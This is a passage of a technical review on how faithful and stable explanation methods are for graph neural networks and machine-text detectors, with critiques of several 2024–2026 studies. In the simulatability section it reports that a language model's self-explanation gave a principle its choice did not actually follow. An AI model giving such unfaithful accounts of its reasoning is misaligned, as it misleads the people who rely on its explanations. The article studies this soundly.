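$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(G) - f(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S))\big] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[f(G) - f(S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S))\big]$$

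With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the corrected fidelity+ removes about a tenth of the explanation's edges. With $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, the corrected fidelity- keeps the whole explanation and about nine-tenths of the other edges. Setting $\alpha_1$ to 1 and $\alpha_2$ to 0 gives the original measures.

To test the correction, Zheng and colleagues took the known correct explanation for each graph and gradually made it worse by removing correct edges and adding wrong ones. They then computed the rank correlation between each measure and the distance from the correct explanation. This correlation should be −1 for fidelity+ and 1 for fidelity−.

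| Network and dataset | Fidelity+ | Corrected fidelity+ | Fidelity- | Corrected fidelity- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |

The correction helped a great deal in most cases, but the user has to choose the two shares, and small shares change what the measure rewards. When an explanation has two edges and $\alpha_1$ is 0.1, 81% of the random selections remove nothing, and redundant evidence counts for almost nothing. In the A, B, C example, removing each highlighted word with probability 0.1 lowers the score by an average of 0.006 if the highlight is A and B, and by 0.04 if it is A and C. Ordinary comprehensiveness reverses this ranking, giving 0.6 for A and B and 0.4 for A and C.

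### Agreement with human-marked evidence

Comparing an explanation with what an expert would highlight tests its plausibility, not its faithfulness. *ERASER* showed that the two can diverge. On film reviews, attention agreed with human markings better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness (0.187 against 0.129).

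*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, October 2026) makes the same point about training. The researchers trained networks to recognise three types of tumour in brain scans. For some networks, they added a training penalty if the heatmap from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method for image networks, failed to move with the scan when they cropped or flipped it.

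The penalty made the heatmaps look more medically sensible. The success rate in the pointing game, which checks whether the brightest point of a heatmap lies inside the region that experts marked, rose from 27.24% to 36.02%, and the share of the heatmap's total weight inside the tumour rose from 11.17% to 18.01%. Faithfulness did not consistently improve. Insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third measure, which removes whole regions, stayed at 0.57.

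These differences in faithfulness are small compared with the variation between groups of patients, and the study used one dataset and one random seed. The deletion and insertion scores also come from different networks, which may react differently to damaged images. The results therefore show only that better agreement with the experts' markings did not predict faithfulness, not that faithfulness stayed the same.

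A heatmap that misses the tumour might still correctly show what the network used. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that networks can predict the tumour type in this dataset from parts of the scan outside the tumour. For pituitary tumours, classification accuracy was above 94% while the pointing game succeeded less than 13% of the time. Researchers have also used the pointing game on text detectors, with documents that are partly human-written and partly machine-written, and a miss there might not mean the explanation is wrong either.

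### Planted ground truth

Researchers can instead build a dataset in which they know what determines the label. They might add a five-node ring to some random graphs, train a GNN to recognise those graphs, and check whether an explainer finds the ring. This is clearer than relying on experts, but it assumes that the network learned to use the ring.

A network may rely on an easier cue than the intended one. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) uses artificial datasets in which the positive graphs contain triangles or pentagons. Removing one edge from every such shape produces the negative graphs, which therefore tend to have fewer edges. A network could partly separate the two classes by edge count alone, and an explainer that accurately reported this would fail the test.

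The bottom row of the table above may be an example. For GIN on Tree-Grid, all the fidelity measures improved as the explanation moved away from the planted answer. Zheng and colleagues count this as a failure of the measures and suspect the network generalised poorly on this task. But if the network had not learned the planted pattern, that pattern could be the wrong explanation of its decisions, and the measures could have been correct.

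Before using planted evidence to judge an explainer, researchers should change only the planted cue and confirm that the network's decision changes. High accuracy is encouraging but doesn't prove which cue the network used.

### Judging graph explanations by generalisation

Zhang and colleagues proposed a measure in February 2026 that needs no known answer for each graph. They reason that a pattern that really causes a label, such as a toxic group in a molecule, should go on predicting it when other properties of the graphs change. Their method has three steps:

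1. Train an ordinary GNN, run an explainer on it, and find the connected pattern that occurs most often in the explanations.
2. Train a new GNN with a penalty for reacting to nodes outside that pattern.
3. Compare the two networks on graphs unlike those in training, such as heavier molecules.

The Explanation-Generalization Score is the relative improvement in accuracy:

$$\mathrm{EGS} = \frac{P_{\text{guided}} - P_{\text{ordinary}}}{P_{\text{ordinary}}} \times 100\%$$

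If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.75, for example, the score is about 7.1%.

Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models across four datasets, four kinds of GNN and eight explainers. In their main results, guiding the network with the known correct pattern gave scores between 0.01% and 10.58%. On MUTAG, most explainers gave smaller improvements than the correct pattern, and one made performance worse in two of the four settings. On the triangle dataset, many explainers scored zero because their most common pattern was a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere and so left the penalty no nodes to act on. Results also depended on the type of network. On one set of molecules, even the correct pattern made GIN perform worse in two settings.

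The positive scores are weaker evidence than they look, because Zhang and colleagues report only the best result among three groups of test graphs. If guidance had no effect and each result were independently as likely to be positive as negative, the best of the three would still be positive seven times out of eight.

The score also measures something other than faithfulness. If the ordinary GNN relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation will identify it, but a network guided by that explanation will generalise badly, so the explainer will get a low score for being accurate. The measure could suit a chemist who wants to learn what makes molecules toxic, but it is less suitable for someone who wants to know why a particular network made a decision.

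### Predicting the model on nearby inputs

A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measure. An observer sees a question, the model's answer and a second question that differs slightly from the first, then predicts the model's answer to the second question. The observer does this once without the model's explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the observer's accuracies without and with the explanation, the normalised simulatability gain is

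$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

An increase from 70% to 79%, for example, is 30% of the possible improvement. A negative value means that the explanations mislead. Ribeiro and colleagues used a similar idea in their study of Anchor and LIME, in which students predicted a classifier's other decisions.

Mayne and colleagues applied the measure to 18 language models' explanations of their own answers. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as observers. On 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease and income, the gain was between 11% and 37%. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger, so the self-explanations seem to contain information about the model that wrote them, not just good general reasons for the answer.

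Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but when the researchers swapped the genders, the model chose to swerve.

This measure tests whether an explanation fits the model's behaviour, not its internal workings. The score also depends on how well the observers use the explanation and which nearby questions the researchers choose.

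Mayne and colleagues avoided damaged inputs by taking both questions in each pair from real data. The two records could differ in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Real essays are rarely that similar, so a comparable test of a text detector would probably need artificially edited essays. Researchers would again have to check that the detector was responding to the intended change and not to the editing.

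## How faithful and stable are subgraph explainers?

GNNExplainer seems to be much better at finding the node features behind a decision than the edges. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) scored it at 0.90 for features and 0.54 for edges when networks classified nodes. They treat 0.5 as chance, though the chance level on their scale can be well below that. Integrated gradients, which wasn't designed for graphs, scored 0.87 for edges. Explanation subgraphs can also be fragile. Changing two edges of a graph can replace more than half of the subgraph without changing the prediction, although the new explanation is sometimes the correct one for the changed graph.

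### Removing edges in order of importance

Nerini and colleagues published their comparison of eight explainers in July 2026. They used three classification datasets (a citation network, a network of GitHub developers, and artificial graphs containing "house" shapes) and two regression datasets, with one node task and one edge task on each. For every task, they trained a graph attention network and a graph convolutional network (GCN), which combines neighbours' vectors using fixed weights, and explained 100 predictions.

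Their measure of faithfulness, pertinence, compares the explainer's ranking with random ones. They remove edges in the explainer's order until the prediction changes or they reach 100 removals. Let $K$ be the number of removals, $C(k)$ the network's output after the first $k$ of them, and $R(k)$ its output after $k$ removals in a random order. For one random order,

$$\text{pertinence} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\big[C(k) < R(k)\big]$$

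Each term is 1 if the explainer's order lowered the output more than the random order did, and 0 otherwise. The final score averages over many random orders. For features, the test replaces values with those of a typical example from another class.

| Explainer (node classification) | Features | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Input × gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 0.61 | 0.68 |
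| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 |

GNNExplainer's edge scores were no better on the other tasks, ranging from 0.48 to 0.60, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for integrated gradients. Nerini and colleagues recommend input × gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient and takes less than 0.03 seconds. GNNExplainer took 0.87 seconds on node classification. The methods differed less in how many edges had to be removed to change the prediction, which averaged 43 when following GNNExplainer's order and 37 when following that of integrated gradients.

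Nerini and colleagues suggest that GNNExplainer does worse because it has no access to the network's internals and relies on random perturbations. This can't be the whole reason, because it adjusts its mask using gradients that pass through the network. A more plausible reason is that its mask often shows only whether an edge helps the prediction, not how much, as He and colleagues found. GNNExplainer also looks for edges that are enough to preserve the prediction, while pertinence is highest for edges whose removal damages the prediction most.

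Nerini and colleagues' comparison leaves out PGExplainer and SubgraphX because it required explainers to have an open-source licence and to score both features and edges on every task. It also does not test whole-graph classification, which a text detector would perform.

#### Is 0.5 really the chance level?

Ties count against the explainer, so a random ranking can score well below 0.5. Suppose a graph has four edges and the prediction changes only when one particular edge is removed. In a perfect ranking, that edge comes first. It also comes first in a quarter of random orders, and each of these ties counts as a failure, so the perfect ranking scores 0.75. A random ranking would average about 0.27.

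Nerini and colleagues mention ties as one reason some explainers scored below 0.5. GNNExplainer's edge ranking may therefore beat a random one by more than its score of 0.54 indicates. Testing a random explainer the same way would have shown by how much, but none of the eight explainers tested was random. Integrated gradients still scored much higher than GNNExplainer on the same networks and predictions.

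### Planted patterns give a different ranking

Li, Geisler and colleagues did include a random explainer in their 2024 study. They generated artificial graphs with planted houses or circles, trained GCNs to classify the nodes, and had each explainer select the top quarter of the edges. They measured accuracy as the number of edges in both the selection and the planted pattern, divided by the number in either. The table gives the range of scores over six graphs, before the researchers altered them.

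| Explainer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.43–0.74 |
| PGExplainer | 0.33–0.73 |
| SubgraphX | 0.11–0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.08–0.14 |
| Random | 0.12–0.18 |

GNNExplainer scored far above random here, while integrated gradients scored below random on five of the six graphs. SubgraphX scored below random on the smallest graph.

The two studies used different graphs, and their software may have converted gradients into edge scores differently. The studies also tested different claims. Li, Geisler and colleagues compared explanations with the pattern that determined the labels, but the network may not have used that pattern. Nerini and colleagues measured how the network responded to removals. This test may favour integrated gradients, which also measures change relative to a baseline. Testing an explainer on one's own network is therefore safer than relying on either ranking.

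### Comparing explanations of different sizes

A third comparison, in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026), favours SeeExplainer, the method the paper introduces. SeeExplainer divides a graph into clusters so that it can score groups of edges that matter only in combination, such as the bonds of a nitro group. The paper's main measure is fidelity+ minus fidelity-, where higher is better. On MUTAG molecules, with a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up neighbours' vectors, SeeExplainer scored 64.2%, PGExplainer 18.3% and GNNExplainer 1.1%.

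The comparison doesn't control for explanation size. Chen and colleagues averaged fidelity over five settings that leave out between 50% and 90% of the graph. SeeExplainer determines the size itself, by keeping any cluster whose removal lowers the network's confidence more than removing a single edge does on average. A large cluster can easily pass that threshold, and large subgraphs tend to have better fidelity.

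On GCNs, GNNExplainer scored within 0.7 percentage points of DeepLIFT, a general-purpose method, on all ten datasets. GNNExplainer's extra optimisation therefore brought no visible gain on these networks, although the two methods may have chosen different edges despite their similar scores. On GINs, their scores often differed widely.

### Re-running the explainer

For Nerini and colleagues, stability means that an explainer gives the same scores when they run it twice on the same network and graph. They scale each list of edge scores to length 1, which gives $\hat{s}_1$ and $\hat{s}_2$, and compute

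$$\text{stability} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat{s}_1 - \hat{s}_2\|$$

then average over many pairs of runs. A deterministic method returns identical scores every time, so the distance is zero and the stability is 1.00 by construction. This was true of six of the eight explainers. GNNExplainer scored between 0.96 and 0.99 for edges, and GraphMask between 0.80 and 0.89.

These numbers overstate how stable the explanations are. The guidelines in *Measuring What Matters* describe 0 as the score for completely random explanations, but two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 would score about 0.65. Stability can also be high when two runs rank edges in opposite orders. For example, if one run gives three edges scores of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.48, and another gives them 0.50, 0.48 and 0.52, the ranking is reversed but the stability is 0.97. That is above the 0.95 threshold the guidelines suggest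 for regulatory reporting.

GNNExplainer's masks may not be this flat in practice. But for someone who sees only the highlighted subgraph, the share of selected edges that reappear in the next run would be a more useful measure.

### Retraining the network

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, tested GNNExplainer's feature scores on two kinds of random graph. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, links join nodes at random, so most nodes have a similar number of links, or degree. A Barabási–Albert graph grows by adding nodes that prefer to link to well-connected ones, which produces a few large hubs. Each graph had 300 nodes, and each node had four features:

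- its degree
- the average degree of its neighbours
- its clustering coefficient, which measures how many of its neighbours are linked to one another
- its core number, the largest $k$ for which it belongs to a group whose members all have at least $k$ links within the group.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov trained GCNs, graph attention networks and GINs with one to four layers. Every network reached 100% accuracy, but GNNExplainer's explanations varied with the type of network, the number of layers, the size of the node vectors and the random seed. Only the clustering coefficient was consistently unimportant. They show the changes in plots rather than as a single number, and describe some of the differences between seeds as quite extreme.

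Similar variation appeared when graph neural networks had to distinguish three kinds of randomised copy of a real network, such as the Internet or US air routes. On the airport data, degree was important in graph isomorphism networks (GINs) with one layer, but for two of the three kinds of copy it was much less important in deeper GINs.

They had expected degree to matter most for telling Erdős–Rényi and Barabási–Albert graphs apart, because the graphs differ mainly in their degree distribution. Instead, neighbours' average degree and core number were often equally or more important. They count this against GNNExplainer, but the networks may have used those features. Both kinds of graph have about the same average degree, and these networks average their node vectors before classifying a graph, so neighbours' degree can be an easier cue. For example, a path of four nodes and a star of four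 nodes both have an average degree of 1.5, but the neighbour-degree feature averages 1.75 in the path and 2.5 in the star. Core number is informative too. If each new node in a Barabási–Albert graph brings three links, almost every node has a core number of 3, while core numbers vary more in an Erdős–Rényi graph.

The variation between seeds is also hard to interpret, because a new seed retrains the network. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge that either the network or GNNExplainer may have reached a different solution. If the network did, the explanation should change. When Nerini and colleagues kept the network fixed, GNNExplainer's feature scores had a stability of 0.96 or 0.97. This suggests that retraining may have caused much of the variation, although the tasks were different and the stability measure is lenient. Re-running GNNExplainer on one of the trained random-graph classifiers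 would show how much its explanations vary without retraining.

### Changing a few edges

Two 2024 studies searched for small changes to a graph that keep the predicted class but alter the explanation. In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) changed two edges per graph, leaving the original explanation's edges in place, and measured what share of the explanation's edges the explainer no longer selected. The table gives their results with GCNs on MUTAG and OGBN-Products, a large network of products.

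| Explainer | OGBN-Products, random changes | OGBN-Products, chosen changes | MUTAG, random changes | MUTAG, chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 21% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| PGExplainer | 8% | 36% | 45% | 65% |
| GSAT | 12% | 32% | 26% | 70% |

The chosen changes also misled four explainers they weren't designed for, including a gradient-based one, replacing 25% to 55% of the edges those explainers selected.

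Molecules in datasets like MUTAG have only about 20 to 30 bonds, so two changes are a substantial edit, which makes the MUTAG results less surprising. Some of GNNExplainer's instability may also come from its random starting values. A trained PGExplainer has no such randomness, yet two random changes still replaced 45% of its explanation on MUTAG. Ordinary data errors could therefore also change explanations, even when nobody is trying to mislead the explainer.

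Li, Geisler and colleagues changed an average of three to seven edges in their artificial graphs, and at most 0.2% of nodes changed class. On one graph, GNNExplainer's accuracy fell from 0.711 to 0.397, PGExplainer's from 0.648 to 0.347, and SubgraphX's from 0.532 to 0.375.

On the same graph, however, the random explainer's accuracy fell from 0.170 to 0.096, the same 44% loss as GNNExplainer's. A random explainer can't be misled, so the changes must have made a high score harder to get. Perhaps they added edges near the classified nodes, so that the top quarter contained more edges outside the planted pattern. On the other five graphs, GNNExplainer lost a larger share of its accuracy than the random explainer did, so this effect doesn't account for the whole drop.

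### Does a changed explanation mean the explainer failed?

When an edit to the graph changes the reason for a decision, the explanation should change too. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two evidence scores, 0.9 from one part of the graph and 0.8 from another. If an edit lowers the first score to 0.7, the output falls to 0.8 and the class stays the same, but the decision now depends on the second part. An explainer that still highlighted the first part would look stable, but its explanation would be wrong.

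Li, Geisler and colleagues assume that this is unlikely when an edit is small and preserves the prediction, but their results leave room for doubt. Although the class almost never changed, the probability of the original class moved by 0.09 to 0.16 on average, so the edits did affect something the network was using.

The nodes that the network classified with at least 90% confidence offer a better test. On the graph described above, their predicted probability changed by only 0.003, but PGExplainer's accuracy on them fell from 0.546 to 0.381. This is stronger evidence against the explainer, but it is not conclusive, because the network's underlying score can change a lot with little effect on a probability near 1.

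A direct check is possible because Li, Pang and colleagues left the original explanation in the altered graph. One could remove the old subgraph from that graph, then separately remove the new one, and compare the effects on the output:

- If only the old subgraph still matters, the explainer has moved away from the real grounds for the decision.
- If only the new one matters, the explainer was right to change.
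- If the network can use either, removing one may have little effect, and one would also have to remove both together.

The percentages of replaced edges can't distinguish these cases, so instability alone doesn't prove that an explainer is unfaithful. But it is a good reason to run this check.

### What researchers mean by stability

Recent papers also use "stability" for other properties. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta, September 2026) defines it as resemblance to the explanations of similar graphs. Its method makes altered copies of a graph, keeps the most similar ones and explains each. It then searches for a subgraph that scores well on fidelity, on containing familiar patterns and on resembling the other explanations. The user sets the weight of each criterion.

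This method was more stable than SubgraphX on MUTAG and on one artificial dataset under both similarity measures that Verma and colleagues tried. On a second artificial dataset, SubgraphX was more stable under one of the two measures. The new method had an advantage because, unlike SubgraphX, it optimises for this kind of stability.

Their stability score also multiplies each resemblance between explanations by the quality of the explanation used for comparison, so a resemblance of 0.5 to an explanation with a quality of 0.8 counts the same as a resemblance of 0.8 to one with a quality of 0.5. The altered copies only have to be similar to the original graph, so the network may classify some of them differently, and the explanations for those copies should then differ too. Verma and colleagues note that a stable explanation need not be faithful when several parts of a graph could support the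 same class.

Chen and colleagues use the word for something else again. If $F(s)$ is an explainer's fidelity at size setting $s$ and $\bar{F}$ is its average over all the settings, their stability score is

$$S(s) = |\bar{F} - F(s)|$$

and lower is better. On MUTAG with a GIN, SeeExplainer scored about 0.0000000002, while the other methods scored between 0.03 and 0.16. It gets almost exactly zero because it ignores the size setting and returns the same subgraph every time. A randomly chosen subgraph would score zero too if the explainer returned it at every setting.

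| What changes | What should stay the same | Studied by |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer's random numbers | Scores for edges and features | Nerini and colleagues |
| The network's training seed | Importance of each feature | Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov |
| A few edges of the graph | Edges in the explanation | Li, Pang and colleagues |
| The graph, replaced by similar ones | General form of the explanation | Verma and colleagues |
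| The size of the explanation | Fidelity | Chen and colleagues |

Someone relying on a single explanation first needs the explainer to give similar explanations when re-run on the same network and graph. If it doesn't, another run could equally well have given them a different explanation. They could run the explainer ten times and count how often each edge appears. If two edges each appear in about half of the runs but rarely together, they may be interchangeable evidence, and the person should see both.

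Agreement between explanations after small edits to the graph is next in importance, because real graphs contain errors, but it needs the removal check described above. Stability under retraining matters more to a researcher who wants to draw general conclusions about the data. Consistent fidelity across subgraph sizes is mainly useful for deciding how large a subgraph to show.

A deterministic explainer such as input × gradient gives the same output every time it is run on the same model and input. Users can therefore skip re-running it and test faithfulness instead, for example by removing the highlighted edges and comparing the effect with that of removing the same number of random edges.

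## Do word-level explanations of text detectors pass tests and help users?

SHAP did best in most of the tests that Schoenegger and colleagues ran on three text detectors, but it didn't measurably help people predict what a detector would decide. LIME sometimes did no better than random scores, and people predicted the detectors' decisions less accurately after seeing its explanations. Participants still rated LIME the most useful of the three explainers. The study was published in 2024 and revised in January 2026, and no later work seems to have repeated its full set of tests on newer detectors.

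### Why text detectors are a hard case

Earlier evaluations of LIME, SHAP and Anchor relied on tasks such as rating the sentiment of reviews. Readers can see why "terrible" should matter in a negative review, and they notice when an explainer highlights something odd. With text detectors, few people know which words should indicate that a machine wrote the text. The evidence may be slight differences in how often ordinary words and constructions appear, so common sense does little to help readers check a highlight.

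Another problem is that the explainers' alterations to a text may themselves be a cue for the detector. People sometimes leave out a word by accident, so a detector could treat a missing word as a sign of human writing. Schoenegger and colleagues found that replacing words with random ones had a similar effect, making texts look more human to the detectors. They also compared several ways of removing words, and none worked equally well for all three detectors.

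### The detectors, texts and settings

The test texts were 305 answers, each 50 to 150 words long, to questions about finance, medicine and computer science. People wrote half of them and ChatGPT wrote the rest. The researchers left out two parts of the source dataset because stray formatting made the human texts trivial to recognise.

Guo and colleagues trained the first detector on the dataset that the test texts came from, and it classified 99% of them correctly. Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI trained the second in 2019 to recognise the output of GPT-2, a much older language model, and it classified 92% correctly. Both are fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The third, DetectGPT, classified 74% correctly and missed 75 of the 152 ChatGPT texts. To save time, Schoenegger and colleagues ran it with a small language model and five reworded copies per text instead of 100.

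They also had to limit the explainers' computation. For the two RoBERTa detectors, LIME used 1,000 altered copies of each text, a fifth of its default, to match SHAP's running time. Anchor often failed to finish a text within an hour, so they lowered its precision threshold to 0.75 and cut its search short. Schoenegger (2024) concedes in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, the master's thesis behind the study, that these limits arguably made the explanations worse. LIME and Anchor might do better with more time, but someone who needs explanations for many texts would face the same time constraints.

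The table shows results averaged over the three detectors. Higher is better in every row, and the random column shows results for explanations with random scores.

| Test | SHAP | LIME | Anchor | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0.692 | 0.546 | 0.589 | 0.565 |
| Fall in accuracy after masking ten words | 50.4% | 46.9% | 28.3% | 51.2% |
| Consistency | 0.695 | 0.136 | 0.160 | −0.167 |
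| Continuity | 0.596 | 0.394 | 0.210 | −0.139 |
| Contrastivity, new ending against old ending | 0.799 | 0.598 | 0.512 | 0.486 |
| Contrastivity, new ending against shared beginning | 0.774 | 0.587 | 0.289 | 0.498 |

### The pointing game

The pointing game tests faithfulness on texts with a known mixture of authors. Schoenegger and colleagues split the documents into sentences, shuffled them and joined them into hybrid documents of about the usual length. If a detector labels a hybrid as machine-written, the test assumes that the machine-written sentences were the reason. An explainer scores a hit when its top word comes from a text of the class that the detector chose:

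$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of hits}}{\text{number of hybrid documents}}$$

Anchor doesn't rank the words in its rules, so it gets partial credit. A four-word rule with three words from the right class counts as 0.75 of a hit.

Random scores can get more than 0.5 because a detector tends to choose the class that supplied more of the text. If 60% of a hybrid's words are machine-written and the detector's answer is "machine", a randomly chosen word is a hit 60% of the time. On average, SHAP was well above this baseline, while LIME did not differ significantly from it ($p = 0.143$). Anchor beat it by 2.4 percentage points, a small difference but a significant one in the researchers' test.

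The results for each detector are less uniform.

| Pointing game | Guo | Solaiman | DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.812 | 0.631 | 0.635 |
| LIME | 0.605 | 0.402 | 0.631 |
| Anchor | 0.681 | 0.492 | 0.596 |
| Random | 0.635 | 0.484 | 0.577 |

SHAP's advantage over LIME comes entirely from the two RoBERTa detectors. On DetectGPT, SHAP and LIME scored practically the same. On the Solaiman detector, LIME did significantly worse than random scores ($p = 0.004$).

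The random score of 0.484 on the Solaiman detector casts some doubt on the test. Words from the predicted class made up slightly less than half of the average hybrid, so the detector did not tend to predict the class that supplied most of the text. Hybrids jump between topics from one sentence to the next, and the detector may have reacted to that incoherence rather than to any particular sentence. If so, LIME's low score is weaker evidence against LIME. SHAP's top word still came from the predicted class 63% of the time, which would be hard to explain if SHAP's scores were unrelated to the detector's behaviour.

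### Masking the highest-ranked words

The second faithfulness test, an erasure test, masks the words that an explanation ranks highest and measures how often the detector still gives the correct answer. Schoenegger and colleagues separated the 810 decisions that were correct before masking from the 105 that were wrong.

For correct decisions, masking SHAP's top ten words lowered accuracy by 50.4%, while masking ten random words lowered it by 51.2%. With ten words masked, SHAP's ranking was therefore no better than a random one. Schoenegger reports in the thesis abstract that SHAP beat the random baseline in both faithfulness tests, even though the table in the thesis contains these two figures.

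This result doesn't prove that SHAP chose the wrong words. Ten masks badly damage such short texts, and random masks may do more damage because they are scattered, while the Partition Explainer's top ten may sit close together. Schoenegger and colleagues add that the test favors words that change the decision soonest when masked in order, which Shapley values aren't designed to find. But LIME and SHAP had both used the same kind of mask to produce their explanations, which should have helped them.

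When a detector makes a wrong decision, masking the words responsible should correct it. Masking ten random words corrected 75.1% of wrong decisions, while masking ten words chosen by SHAP corrected 62.3% and ten chosen by LIME corrected 57.3%. Random masking doesn't target the misleading words, so many of these corrections probably came from damage to the text. Masking the words chosen by Anchor corrected every case, but Anchor's rules often contain only a few words, so its result at ten words may come from a small number of documents.

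Most of these errors also differ from the false accusations that worry students. DetectGPT made 78 of the 105 mistakes. Across all detectors, 88 mistakes were missed ChatGPT texts, and only 17 were human texts labeled as machine-written. The test therefore provides very little evidence about explanations of false accusations.

### Consistency, continuity and contrastivity

Schoenegger and colleagues tested stability in three ways. Consistency and continuity both use Krippendorff's $\alpha$, a measure of agreement:

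$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement between the explanations, and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

#### Re-running the explainer

For consistency, they explained the same decision five times. LIME's 0.136 and Anchor's 0.160 are far too low for anyone to rely on a single run. (The appendix figures for Anchor on the three detectors average 0.18, so one of them may contain an error.)

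SHAP's average agreement of 0.695 comes from scores of exactly 1 on the Guo and Solaiman detectors and 0.084 on DetectGPT. Agreement was perfect on the first two because SHAP's Partition Explainer groups words by a fixed procedure and these detectors always give the same output for the same text. DetectGPT generates new rewordings each time, so its score for a text varies, and SHAP's explanation varies with it. Using five rewordings instead of 100 makes this noise about 4.5 times as large. LIME and Anchor also had agreement below 0.1 on DetectGPT, so none of the explainers gave repeatable explanations of this version of the detector.

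SHAP's perfect scores therefore follow from its design, which is partly why the researchers included the other two tests.

#### Editing the text without changing the decision

To test continuity, Schoenegger and colleagues replaced one random word with text from T5, a small language model. They kept only the edits that left the detector's decision unchanged, and compared the explanations of the unchanged text before and after each edit. SHAP's agreement was 0.896 on the Guo detector and 0.812 on the Solaiman detector, but only 0.081 on DetectGPT, where LIME's was 0.265.

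Oddly, LIME's explanations agreed more on average when the text changed (0.394) than when it stayed the same (0.136). Schoenegger's thesis suggests this is probably because the software reset its random number generator before each explanation in the continuity test, so LIME removed much the same words from each version of a text. Someone who runs LIME on two drafts of an essay without fixing the random seed should expect agreement below 0.394.

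The researchers acknowledge that the figures may also understate continuity, because some edits may have changed what the detector based its decision on without changing the decision.

#### Editing the text until the decision changes

Contrastivity is the opposite requirement. If two similar texts receive different decisions, their explanations should differ in the right place. To create such pairs, the researchers removed words from the end of a text and had another language model write a new ending, repeating this with more words removed until the detector changed its decision. They discarded a pair if this replaced more than half of the original text.

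The two texts share a beginning, so the change of ending must have caused the new decision. An explainer passes the first check if the new ending has a higher average score for the new decision than the old ending did. It passes the second if the new ending also scores higher than the shared beginning.

Overall, SHAP passed each check for more than three-quarters of the pairs. On the first check, its rate was about 93% for the Guo detector, 92% for the Solaiman detector and 59% for DetectGPT. These results are probably the study's best evidence that SHAP identifies what a detector responds to, because the researchers had seen the edit change the decision. However, they cover only large edits, such as a rewritten ending, which are easier to find than a single phrase that changed a decision.

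The second check does not compare Anchor fairly with the random baseline. Anchor scored 0.289, much worse than random, but a one-word rule can pass only if that word is in the new ending, while the random baseline scores every word in the text.

Across these tests, the evidence for SHAP comes from the two RoBERTa detectors. SHAP did mostly poorly on DetectGPT, but the tests used a stripped-down, noisy version of that detector, so the results may not hold for zero-shot detectors in general.

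### Can people predict the detector?

Schoenegger and colleagues also ran a forward-simulation study, which measures whether explanations help people predict a model's decisions. They recruited 36 students with a background in computer science, 27 of whom had never worked with explanation methods. Each participant dealt with one detector and one explainer, in four phases:

1. Study 18 texts along with the detector's decisions.
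2. Predict the detector's decisions on 18 other texts.
3. Study the first 18 texts again, now with explanations.
4. Predict the decisions on the second 18 texts again.

Participants had to predict the detector's answer, even if they thought it was wrong. They never saw explanations for the texts they were judging, so the explanations they did see could help only if participants learned something general from them. To make this possible, the researchers matched each text in the first set with one in the second set that had a similar explanation.

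Twelve people used each explainer, making 216 predictions per explainer in each round. The last column gives the average response, on a 1-to-5 scale, to a statement that the explanation made clear why the detector decided as it did.

| Explainer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in correct predictions | Understood why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.755 | 0.778 | +5 | 3.06 |
| Anchor | 0.694 | 0.699 | +1 | 2.57 |
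| LIME | 0.741 | 0.644 | −21 | 3.60 |

The gains with SHAP and Anchor were too small to distinguish from chance. With LIME, accuracy fell by almost ten percentage points, or 13% of its starting value ($p = 0.006$). Yet participants rated LIME highest on average for helping them understand how the detector worked and for being likely to help them predict its behaviour.

Ratings and performance diverged most on the Solaiman detector. The four people who saw LIME explanations of it gave an average rating of 4.00 for understanding its decisions, the highest of any group, but their accuracy fell from 0.681 to 0.569. Schoenegger notes that Hase and Bansal had found a similar mismatch in 2020, on sentiment analysis and income prediction.

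#### How strong is the evidence against LIME?

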